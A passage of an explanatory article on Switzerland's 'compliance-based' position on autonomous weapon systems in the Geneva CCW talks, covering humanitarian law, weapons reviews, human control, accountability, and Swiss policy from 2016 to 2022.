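# Switzerland's "compliance-based" approach to autonomous weapons and its move toward new international rules

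## The Geneva talks and the law behind the Swiss papers

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human action. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts mines among these weapons, along with the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. An autonomous weapon may or may not use artificial intelligence.

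States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. From 2016 Swiss diplomats proposed a distinctive approach there, which they called "compliance-based". It starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they may harm, and asks whether an autonomous weapon can meet the law's requirements and with what human involvement. Over the next ten years Switzerland moved toward supporting new international rules, though how far that support extends to legally binding rules is open to question.

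### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, a treaty with 128 states parties. The treaty itself contains mostly procedural rules, and its prohibitions are in separate protocols. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists five, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them, and the ICRC cites that ban as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

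Any party may propose a sixth protocol. If a majority of the parties, and no fewer than eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference and invites all states. Any protocol the conference adopts enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to it. No state has to accept the new protocol, because a state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but may decline the others.

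Those thresholds are low, and on paper twenty willing states could soon have a protocol in force among themselves, but a conference would have to adopt it first. Article 8 of the convention provides only that a conference "may agree" on a new protocol, and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to Article 8 without setting a majority. The parties work by consensus, so any state that objects to a draft protocol can stop the others from adopting it, even though it could simply decline to join.

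This has happened more than once. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames "a few countries" for blocking progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the CCW's 2021 review conference. At the next conference, in November 2026, Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" was enough to remove it from the final text, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Both accounts come from groups that campaign for treaties and are critical of the consensus rule.

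The case for staying with the CCW is its membership, which includes all the major military powers, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' web page *Conventional weapons*. States have gone outside the CCW before, to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and Switzerland belongs to both treaties. The Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, saw a risk that some countries would do the same for autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty would avoid the veto, but the states that use the veto probably wouldn't join.

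### The talks from 2014 to 2026

- 2014 to 2016: The parties held three informal meetings of experts, one a year. The chairs wrote up the discussions under their own responsibility, and the meetings took no decisions on rules.
- December 2016: The CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. It first met in November 2017, under Amandeep Singh Gill of India.
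- November 2019: The annual meeting of the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the GGE had drafted.
- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference met without agreed recommendations from the GGE and prolonged its work.
- 2023: The parties told the GGE to agree by consensus on what an instrument might contain, leaving open whether it would bind in law, and to report to the next review conference. The draft that grew out of this is the "rolling text".
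- 2026: The GGE held the last session of this three-year mandate in September. In November the Seventh Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules.

The guiding principles are the closest the talks came to common ground in the first half of this period. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary by a digital policy observatory, reports that they include that IHL continues to apply to these weapons, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, and that developers must assess and reduce risks while designing and testing them. Ten of the eleven principles date from 2018. The advocacy group Article 36 (2019) notes that the 2019 version added only one paragraph, which says that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law.

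None of the eleven guiding principles creates a legal obligation. The meeting that endorsed them could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported. The principles also leave open how much human involvement is enough to ensure compliance, and at what point in the weapon's life it must occur. In 2019 the GGE listed the "type and degree" of human-machine interaction among the matters that still needed clarification.

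### The rules on attacks and the review of new weapons

Every state in the talks accepts that IHL applies, so much of the argument is about three of its rules. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the tractor in the next field. The rule also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

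Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close to it. An attack is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander must not attack one parked army truck if the only way to destroy it is to bring down the inhabited apartment block beside it.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, if the market next to an ammunition depot closes at dusk and nothing is lost by waiting, the planner should schedule the attack for after the market closes.

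These rules govern each attack, while Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review types of weapon long before they are used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. IHL bans outright any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances.

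Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, and practice is uneven. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the CCW parties undertook to "urge and support" states that did not yet conduct reviews, which implies that some did not. Switzerland does conduct them, and its government described the method in a report of August 2020, excerpted in Konstandakis's teaching case *Switzerland, Voluntary Report on Implementation of IHL*. Before design begins, the responsible authority identifies the relevant rules and decides how to carry out the assessment. Before development or purchase, it assesses whether the army can use the weapon lawfully, and it drafts regulations, operating concepts and training. Before the troops receive the weapon, it checks whether the regulations and training are enough to ensure that they *will* use it lawfully. The Swiss review thus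 covers the instructions for a weapon and the people who use it, as well as the weapon itself.

### What autonomy changes

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for two hours, set to strike anything that matches the radar signature of a certain type of tank. The commander knows the valley, the time limit and the signature, but not which tank the munition will hit, when, or who will be standing next to it. As is standard for such weapons, a sensor reading that fits a general "target profile" triggers the strike, with no further human choice.

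All three rules become harder to apply. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so the profile may serve distinction well enough unless the crew is trying to surrender. A civilian lorry is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, which cannot be determined from its shape. People are even harder to classify, because a fighter can be wounded at any moment and a civilian can take part in hostilities for an hour and then go home. Proportionality requires a judgement about whoever is near the target at the moment of impact, and the commander has to make it in advance, without knowing where the strike will happen. An operator who cannot see that circumstances have changed cannot call the strike off.

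The ICRC argues that the legal assessment should be made earlier, when an autonomous weapon is activated. IHL's obligations fall on humans, so a human has to make the assessment, and activation is the last certain opportunity to do so. In the ICRC's view, the attack therefore begins at activation, and the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about when an "attack" begins. If its reading is right, commanders would need tight limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration, because nobody could foresee every possible strike without them.

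Machine learning makes the weapons review harder. If a system's functioning can change after activation, or if it is too opaque for anyone to predict or explain its output, the reviewer cannot tell how the weapon the army is about to adopt will behave. The ICRC compares using such a system to "blind firing" and considers it already unlawful.

The ICRC wants a treaty, and some of its conclusions lean that way. But its central point is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon. If the weapon selects the target after activation, the user has not selected it. How serious this is depends on the conditions of use. The ICRC itself says armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. A ship's defensive gun on the open sea poses few of the problems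 that the munition over the valley does. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those conditions.

### The positions in the talks

States disagree about how much to prohibit and whether new rules should be legally binding. These are separate questions, and a government can change its position on one but not the other.

Pakistan called for a ban on all autonomous weapons in 2013, the same year that non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the same demand.

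A larger camp now wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, often called a two-tier approach. The ICRC has recommended new binding rules since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require human supervision. Before the review conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations on such rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of new law argue that IHL leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

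A political declaration would state principles, such as the need for human control and accountability, without being legally binding. France and Germany took this approach in 2019, when they presented the guiding principles as a political declaration within the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. A declaration is quicker to obtain than a treaty and easier for a reluctant power to sign, but it is also easier to ignore.

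Le Poidevin reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. On this view, IHL already covers autonomous weapons fully and clearly enough. This is a stronger claim than the shared premise that IHL applies, because a state can accept that premise and still find the law too vague about what it requires of someone who activates a weapon and then waits.

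After the 2020 sessions, the GGE's chair observed that these options are not necessarily mutually exclusive. A declaration can precede a treaty, and a clarification of existing law can provide the content for either.

### Switzerland's standing

Switzerland hosts the talks, but its standing in this field comes more from its long work with the ICRC on compliance with IHL. In 2008 the two led the process behind the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. One part of the document explains how existing legal obligations apply to such companies, the other collects good practices, and neither adds new treaty law.

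A more ambitious project followed between July 2012 and April 2015, when Switzerland and the ICRC held nine meetings on how to improve respect for IHL in general, with more than 140 states taking part. The ICRC's final report, *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015), proposed a regular Meeting of States at which governments would report on their own compliance and discuss legal questions. Participation would have been voluntary, and the states consulted made clear that they did not want a new treaty or changes to the Geneva Conventions.

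The Swiss foreign ministry has supported research by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) into the kind and degree of human control over autonomous weapons that law and ethics require. The ministry describes its own working paper on the subject as "widely read". The ICRC cites a 2021 Swiss submission when it argues that IHL requires human judgement in context.

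Both earlier projects started from law that states had already accepted, set out what it required in practice, and produced non-binding results. Swiss diplomats took much the same approach to autonomous weapons in 2016.

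## The compliance-based papers of 2016 and 2017

Swiss diplomats brought their first paper, *Towards a "compliance-based" approach to LAWS*, to the last informal expert meeting, in April 2016. They submitted the second, *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the GGE's first session, in November 2017, as working paper 9 (WP.9). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a joint Dutch and Swiss paper for that session, *Weapons Review Mechanisms* (WP.5).

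While other delegations argued over whether to ban autonomous weapons, Switzerland first wanted to establish what existing law already prohibited. In a report to the UN covering 2014 to 2016, it called for talks centred on "strict observance" of international humanitarian law (IHL).

### A broad working definition

Most states at the 2017 session wanted a working definition of autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether it should cover existing weapons. Acheson reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that France, Germany and Russia wanted to include only future systems. The United Kingdom had in mind a machine that could understand its commander's broad intent and work out for itself how to achieve it, which is far beyond what a loitering munition could do.

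Switzerland's working definition in WP.9 was broad. Under it, an autonomous system makes a growing number of the determinations in the "targeting cycle" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) that a human operator used to make. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and a fairly simple machine can have some of it.

According to Acheson's *Losing control* (2017), the Swiss delegation said it included existing technology in its definition because this helps to show how a system can comply with IHL. The delegation accepted that regulation might later need a narrower definition, and it offered its own without ruling that out.

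A broad definition suits this approach better than it would suit a ban. A ban would outlaw every weapon that meets the definition, whereas the Swiss approach only subjects it to a legal test, which a naval gun that shoots down missiles over open water can pass. Still, the delegation wasn't entirely consistent. It told the same session that "most" agreed autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This is hard to reconcile with any broad definition, since, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, most of the world's navies have used such guns for decades.

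### From existing law to human control

The argument starts from the shared premise that existing law applies. According to Acheson's *Laws for LAWS* (2016), Switzerland's 2016 paper named IHL and human rights law as relevant to the development and use of these weapons, and international criminal law as the basis for holding individuals responsible. WP.9 contains the same premise, that the weapons "must remain in compliance with existing international law", as quoted in *Switzerland's dangerous neutrality on «Killer Robots»*, a critique by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus.

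On its own, this doesn't settle much. When the GGE put a similar sentence into its guiding principles, the advocacy group Article 36 complained that it "adds nothing", because nobody had argued otherwise. But Switzerland also asked whom the law addresses. *Keeping Control* (2017), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, collects the Swiss statements on this. Switzerland argued that the Geneva Conventions assume that states and individual humans will carry out the rules. The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, and the provisions on war crimes presuppose a human offender. Many of the central rules also call for "evaluative decisions and value judgements".

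In the 2016 paper, Switzerland found it "difficult today to conceive of" an autonomous weapon that could reliably comply with all obligations under IHL "without any human control in the use of force". The Swiss delegation said much the same in November 2017.

The wording is cautious. "Today" makes the claim a judgement about current technology, which better machines could overturn. The Holy See, by contrast, told the talks that machines inherently lack the human qualities that compliance requires, an objection that no advance in engineering would answer. The phrase "without any human control" also limits the claim to weapons with no human control at all, leaving open whether a weapon with a little human control is acceptable.

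Switzerland asked "what kind and level of human involvement" the law requires at each phase of a weapon's life, from concept, development and testing through programming to the moment of engagement. Control could mean real-time supervision, or an override that a person or the system itself triggers. In 2017 the delegation added that human control must be sufficient to ensure that the weapon's use does not produce unlawful outcomes. This control must include preparatory measures to implement IHL, and someone must supervise how they are carried out.

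This standard sets no fixed minimum. At the same session, the United States similarly rejected a single level of human judgement for all weapons. Unlike the United States, Switzerland considered weapons without any human control unacceptable on both ethical and legal grounds.

Switzerland accepted that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine is a moral problem, but wanted to discuss the ethics separately. One reason for doing so is that the problem would remain even if the machine obeyed the law perfectly. But the legal and ethical questions overlap if IHL itself calls for value judgements, as Switzerland argued. A reviewer who asks whether a machine can apply the rule of proportionality is then already asking a partly moral question. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher on the session's legal and ethical panel, similarly said that applying proportionality involves values.

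The two papers differ more in status than in argument. The 2016 paper was an informal contribution, while the 2017 paper was an official document of a group with a mandate. The later title drops the words "towards" and "lethal". Brazil and Ireland objected to "lethal" at the 2017 session, and Brazil pointed out that IHL also covers the destruction of civilian structures.

### A munition that circles for two hours

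For example, an army's munition again circles for two hours, but this time it is over farmland with one road, and its target profile is the shape and heat pattern of a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The commander activates the munition at 2:00. At 3:20 a launcher pulls off the road, and a bus full of people leaving a nearby town stops behind it. The munition dives because the launcher matches the profile.

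| When | Who judges | What they judge | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before | Engineers and military planners | Which vehicles the profile should match | Recordings of launchers and of whatever other trucks they thought to include |
| Before the army adopts the weapon | Legal reviewers | Whether the army can use it lawfully, and within what limits | Test results, the draft instructions, the expected conditions of use |
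| Two o'clock | The commander | Whether launchers are likely to appear, who else might be there, how much civilian harm would be excessive | Intelligence reports and drone pictures, perhaps an hour old |
| Twenty past three | Nobody, unless an operator is watching | Whether a strike on this launcher, beside this bus, is lawful | The sensors register a match; only an operator with a live picture would see the bus |

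The commander judged proportionality for a road that looked empty, so nobody weighed the people on the bus against the launcher.

The army could bring the munition within the Swiss standard in several ways. It could cut the two hours to ten minutes, so that the drone pictures are still roughly accurate when the munition strikes. It could require a live video link and an operator who can abort. Or it could try to build a munition that assesses proportionality by itself. Switzerland's position was that legal reviewers would then have to examine that ability too, which is much harder than checking whether a sensor can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. The original two hours might be lawful over an empty desert.

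So the same munition can be acceptable in one place but not in another. This is consistent with IHL, which judges attacks in their circumstances, but it leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides what is sufficient. The Netherlands held that humans can exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop" of planning and activation, so the commander's decision at two o'clock could be enough. Brazil replied that the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible, but that only control in the "inner loop" can show whether a weapon is compatible with IHL. On Brazil's view, the army needs the operator with the video link.

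Switzerland did not choose between them. At the 2017 session it asked the expert panel how to define or delimit human control. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC answered that supervision and the ability to intervene after activation matter more as the situation becomes more complex. Her answer supports using the live link where civilians may use the road, but only as a matter of degree.

### The weapons review as the procedural half

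A state that develops or buys a weapon has to apply the test in WP.9, most naturally during the weapons review. WP.5, the joint paper with the Netherlands, deals with that procedure. The Netherlands later told the GGE that the paper covers the review process "in depth", along with the difficulties of conducting reviews.

Switzerland and the Netherlands both had working procedures for reviewing weapons, and both are among the nine countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017). In Switzerland, a defence ministry ordinance requires a review before the army acquires a weapon, and the ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section is responsible for it. The Netherlands considered the existing legal framework sufficient, while Switzerland told PAX that it was still assessing whether further regulation was needed. The Swiss government nevertheless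 rejected a ban in 2017, as Swissinfo reported.

In the statements quoted in PAX's survey, Switzerland acknowledges that autonomous weapons are hard to review. The difficulty is partly technical, because nobody was sure how to test such systems meaningfully, and partly conceptual. Reviewers of a conventional weapon can assume that a soldier will make the legal judgements in the field, but if the machine makes some of them, the reviewers have to assess its judgement as well. In November 2017 the delegation also pointed out that an autonomous weapon may exchange data with other systems in a network. Some of those systems may never have been reviewed, because nobody considered them weapons, and the connection may change whether they are legally suitable.

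Switzerland proposed some practical steps:

- States could build safeguards against malfunction into some systems, such as a human override.
- Reviewers should understand how predictable a system is, especially when it meets other autonomous systems.
- They should assess its resistance to cyber-attacks and to errors in programming and deployment.
- States could study existing weapons with limited autonomy and apply the lessons to more autonomous ones.
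- Governments should share best practices and standards.

In 2015, a year before the first paper, Switzerland had also said that if a state cannot reliably assess whether a system will act predictably and lawfully, "the system should not be fielded". This rule is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. An army that could not show how its munition behaves near civilian traffic would have to leave it unused, or at least keep it away from roads.

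But each state would apply the rule to itself, as the advocacy group Article 36 (2016) objected in a briefing for the meeting at which Switzerland presented its first paper. Only states that were considering autonomous weapons would review them, and they would not have to tell anyone the result or even that a review was taking place. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. These states considered different bodies of law, and only some included human rights law. The group also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. Above all, states had not agreed how much human control the law requires, so their reviewers had no common standard to apply.

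In the case of the munition over the farmland, one army's reviewers might require a live video link, while another's might accept the commander's judgement at two o'clock. Both armies would have met their duty to conduct a review, but only the first would have an operator who could see the bus.

Switzerland answered that national reviews, with some adaptation, could ensure that weapons were lawful "if rigorously implemented", and that states should learn from one another's methods. This meets part of the objection, since sharing methods would help a state that wants to review well but doesn't know how. It would do little about a state that prefers a lenient reading of the law. Lawand called national reviews crucial but warned the 2017 session that relying on them alone could let some states go ahead with minimal limits while others held back.

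In a discussion paper for the November 2017 session, *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*, the advocacy group Article 36 proposed reviews as one way to implement a new international rule on human control. The dispute was therefore about whether reviewers need such a rule to work from. The critics had the better case, since Switzerland itself said that existing law left open the kind and level of human control. By 2024, Switzerland was supporting specific international prohibitions and regulations (Switzerland, 2024).

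### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Switzerland held that states "remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm" when they use autonomous weapons, even if the cause is a malfunction or some other unexpected outcome. The Swiss delegation explained in November 2017 that this responsibility depends on who decided to use the weapon, whatever kind of weapon it is.

Individual guilt is harder to establish. A weapon has no legal personality, so a court would have to look at the humans around it: commanders, operators, programmers, engineers and technicians. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. According to the analysis in PAX's survey, the doctrine does not strictly apply to a commander who fails to control a machine. But the commander may directly violate the duties of distinction,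 proportionality and precaution. Whether anyone is liable then depends on what the crime requires the accused to have known or intended (*mens rea*).

In the illustration, a commander who activated the munition knowing that the town was evacuating along that road could well be guilty of a crime, but probably not one who had good reason to think the road was empty. Engineers who had tested the profile properly probably would not be guilty either.

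The think tank foraus argues that lawmakers wrote international humanitarian law when artificial intelligence was science fiction, and that the law does not cover a "killer robot gone rogue". It expects gaps in individual criminal responsibility and state accountability where no human can override the machine after activation.

Under the Swiss position, a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing to a malfunction. But the responsibility Switzerland described applies only to unlawful acts, and a strike can kill civilians without breaking any rule, for example when a careful commander could not have foreseen the harm. foraus proposes that a treaty should at least make states respond to any damage their autonomous weapons cause, whatever the circumstances, which would go beyond existing law.

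The foraus point about individual responsibility is stronger, and others had made it before. At the 2016 meeting, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that a commander could not have foreseen a robot's unpredictable actions, and that nobody can punish a machine. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands saw no gap in responsibility, since a human always decides to deploy the weapon. Argentina doubted that commanders could understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable for that decision.

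Ordinary weapons also sometimes go astray without anyone committing a crime. But if an army routinely left the final judgement to a machine, cases with no guilty human could become common. The analysis in PAX's survey takes this into account, suggesting that as armed forces delegate more of a soldier's functions, it may become appropriate to extend a commander's duty of supervision to autonomous weapons under the commander's direct control. It describes this step as *de lege ferenda*, meaning law that does not yet exist.

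## From a political declaration to proposed prohibitions, 2017 to 2022

### A motion for a ban in 2017

On 17 March 2017, eight months before Switzerland submitted WP.9, the Social Democratic member of parliament Chantal Galladé introduced motion 17.3214. The motion went much further than WP.9, calling on the government to work internationally for a legal prohibition of autonomous weapons. A motion binds the Swiss government if both chambers of parliament pass it.

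In the motion *For an international prohibition of autonomous weapons*, Galladé (2017) argued that algorithms, however clever, can never distinguish with certainty between combatants and civilians, and that nobody could ever determine who was responsible for war crimes committed with such weapons. Galladé also expected them to threaten Switzerland's security rather than add to it. The motion did not cover remotely piloted armed drones, or vehicles that can navigate but not fire on their own.

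Under the argument about certainty, a machine would have to meet a stricter standard than the rule on precautions sets for a soldier. An army might comply with that rule while using an autonomous weapon in some places. Swiss diplomats in Geneva were making similar arguments at the time, in which compliance depended on the circumstances.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, rejected the motion and a similar request from another member of parliament, Beat Flach. It had "reservations" about a ban and first wanted to clarify which kinds of autonomy in weapons were "desirable", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", according to Swissinfo's *Poll* (2019). The foreign minister, Didier Burkhalter, told parliament that the CCW should clarify all the issues before anyone decided on a ban, as Swissinfo's *What’s to be done about killer robots?* (2018) reported. The Swiss disarmament ambassador,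 Sabrina Dallafior, later said that autonomy might be acceptable or even desirable if, for example, it made a weapon so precise that it harmed no civilians.

This reply left room for a ban on "unacceptable" weapons but tied the decision to a forum that works by consensus. Galladé had expected the CCW parties to start formal negotiations in 2018, but they did not.

### The preference for a political declaration in 2019

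In March 2019 the Swiss delegation said at the talks that it remained convinced "that a political declaration represents the most promising way forward". According to the delegation's remarks quoted by Swissinfo, states would affirm in the declaration that IHL applies and that ensuring respect for it is central. They would accept responsibility for wrongful acts and guarantee that individuals could also be held responsible. They would also recognise that unpredictable weapons are in nobody's interest and that no weapon should be used "without appropriate human control".

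The Swiss statements of 2016 and 2017 already contained most of this. A declaration would have turned Switzerland's reading of the law into a joint statement without creating new obligations, and the word "appropriate" would have left open how much control was required. Swissinfo quotes no reason for preferring a declaration to a treaty. Later that year France and Germany presented the guiding principles as such a declaration.

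In a YouGov poll that Swissinfo reported in November 2019, 72% of Swiss respondents thought their country should support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The poll covered ten European countries, and support was highest in Ireland (81%) and the Netherlands (80%). Across all ten, 13% of respondents thought their country should not support a ban, and 14% did not know or preferred not to answer.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll, and Swissinfo gives no sample size, so the figures are only a rough guide. They also don't show whether respondents would have been satisfied with a ban limited to weapons that no army could use lawfully, which is close to what Switzerland later proposed.

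### The 2020 commentary and human control

In 2020 the GGE's chair asked states how they would put the guiding principles into practice at national level. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that Switzerland wrote its own commentary, while nine other states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, submitted a joint one. According to SIPRI, the chair identified six recurring points of agreement in the written contributions, including that states still had to work out the type and extent of human involvement.

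Switzerland affirmed that year that three kinds of autonomous weapon would be unlawful, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy 2022–2025* (2022):

- weapons whose outcomes nobody can reasonably predict;
- weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires;
- weapons that an army cannot otherwise use in accordance with IHL.

In 2016 Switzerland had said only that it was hard to conceive of a lawful weapon without any human control. The 2020 list is more useful to legal reviewers because they can test whether a weapon behaves predictably and whether its operators can confine its effects. The last item only repeats that unlawful weapons are prohibited, so it gives reviewers no additional test.

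The commentary also contained more detail on human control. Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ weapons*, a comparison of 30 state commentaries and working papers for the advocacy group Article 36, picks out three Swiss points:

- **Target profiles.** Switzerland proposed limiting a weapon's target profile according to the environment in which it operates. A profile loose enough for an empty desert would be too broad for a road with civilian traffic. Minor cites only Switzerland for this proposal.
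- **Systems that "evolve".** Switzerland was concerned about weapons whose behaviour might change, the same difficulty that machine learning poses for a weapons review.
- **No single level of control.** Like Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, Switzerland held that the control a weapon needs can vary with the weapon and the context.

Minor accepts that control will vary, and therefore wants states to discuss individual attacks rather than weapons in general. Otherwise, the discussion could focus too much on technical features such as self-destruct mechanisms, some of them for weapons that do not exist yet. Minor thinks states should first agree on principles, above all that people must control the time, place and target of each use of force. The Swiss proposal on target profiles comes fairly close to this, since it ties the weapon's settings to a particular place.

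Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that, at the GGE's September 2020 session, states from Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Latin America called for a legally binding instrument and described its advantages over a political declaration.

### The proposal and the joint statement of 2021

Bruun explains in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the GGE's task since 2019 had been to clarify, and possibly develop, the "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. The phrase covers both rules and military practice, and states could agree to it without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

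In 2021 the Swiss mission to the UN proposed regulating autonomous weapons. With this proposal, Switzerland joined the countries "pushing for legally binding measures", according to Swissinfo's *Ban on ‘killer robots’ faces showdown in Geneva* (2022). The proposal is probably the Swiss commentary that Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists for April to June.

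Swissinfo's description is stronger than the government's own language. In February 2022 the Federal Council still presented non-binding principles as an alternative to a protocol. But it also said that Switzerland had already opposed, in its national submissions, weapons designed to operate, or capable of operating, outside effective human control. So by 2021 Switzerland had probably decided which weapons it wanted to rule out, but had not committed to a binding instrument as the only way to do so.

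On 17 December 2021, at the end of the Sixth Review Conference, Switzerland read out a joint statement for sixteen states, including itself. The group included all nine states that wrote the joint 2020 commentary, as well as Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa and Sweden. Switzerland (2021) and its partners said that the GGE's failure to agree on recommendations had "disappointed us deeply", and that its mandate for 2022 should have been clearer and more ambitious. They also asked states to invoke the consensus rule "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

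The sixteen said that autonomous weapons which cannot comply with IHL "are de facto outlawed and their use must be prevented". "De facto" is slightly odd, since using such a weapon would be illegal, not just ruled out in practice. It probably means that no treaty names these weapons, but an army could not use them without breaking existing rules.

The signatories did not ask for a treaty, a protocol or a declaration in the statement. They acknowledged that they differed on substance, and some, such as Germany and Brazil, had taken quite different positions on new law.

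### The arms control strategy of February 2022

The Federal Council approved its first arms control strategy on 2 February 2022. The strategy's annex on autonomous weapons responds to a January 2021 request from the Security Policy Committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The committee had asked the government to assess what a doctrine for autonomous weapons and military AI could look like in light of international ethical standards. Unlike the 2017 motion, the request did not call for a ban, and the government accepted it.

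In the annex, the Swiss Federal Council distinguishes "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. Both can select targets and use force after activation. A fully autonomous weapon can do so outside "a clear and effective system of human control", while a partially autonomous weapon operates within defined limits and under sufficient control. Weapons that use autonomy only for other functions, such as movement, belong to neither group. These are working definitions, and the government expected they might change.

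Switzerland does not intend to buy fully autonomous weapons, but the think tank foraus considers such an assurance insufficient without a binding instrument. Switzerland wants to prevent fully autonomous weapons that are not reliable or predictable enough to carry out a commander's intent, that could operate outside their set limits, or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. A final criterion again covers any other weapon that an army cannot use lawfully.

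It is unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon could fall outside all of these criteria. If none could, the criteria only explain why such weapons are unlawful. If some could, Switzerland would not be trying to prevent those, even though it wants human control over every weapon.

For partially autonomous weapons the government wants limits and duties instead of prohibition. How much control is enough depends on three things:

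- **The setting.** A weapon needs closer control where many civilians are likely to be present than where only military targets are.
- **The weapon.** Its mobility and the length of time it operates both matter.
- **The target.** A battle tank needs less immediate control than a soldier, who may surrender, or a bridge, which may lose its military significance.

The government also lists measures for different stages of a weapon's life. Engineers could build in a fail-safe for malfunctions and a "black box" that records what the system did. A human who understands the situation must decide whether to deploy the weapon and set its limits, and operators should be able to deactivate it for as long as possible and appropriate. The government believes some weapons already in use meet this standard, such as artillery shells with sensors that locate their own targets and short-range defences against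 missiles.

The government also objects to systems whose functioning nobody can adequately understand, much as the ICRC (2022) does. Unlike the ICRC, it did not propose prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. It said only that ethical considerations would be relevant to controlling them.

The government wanted a regulation within the CCW, "for example in the form of a new protocol", which would bind the states that joined it. But it had not decided which framework would best rule out unlawful weapons. For weapons that armies could use lawfully, it considered either a binding protocol or a set of basic principles possible, and it drafted its proposals to suit whichever form states chose. This was a considerable shift towards a protocol since 2019, when it had preferred the political declaration.

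The commitments for 2022 to 2025 are similarly open, since the government could fulfil all of them without a new treaty. Abroad, Switzerland undertook to propose rules that prevent unlawful weapons and regulate the others, and to promote dialogue on responsible military use. At home, it would follow technical developments, carry out weapons reviews consistently and build up the defence ministry's expertise on ethics.

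### The paper for 23 states in March 2022

Five weeks later, on 11 March, Switzerland presented a "sign post" paper to the GGE on behalf of 23 states. The group was more Latin American than the December group, with states such as Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru, and it also included Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and the State of Palestine. Half of the December signatories did not join, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Brazil did not join either, so absence does not necessarily indicate opposition to binding rules.

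The paper has fourteen points. In the main ones, Switzerland (2022) and its partners took the following positions:

- Humans must make the decisions on the use of force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- States must not develop, deploy or use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which are "de facto already prohibited".
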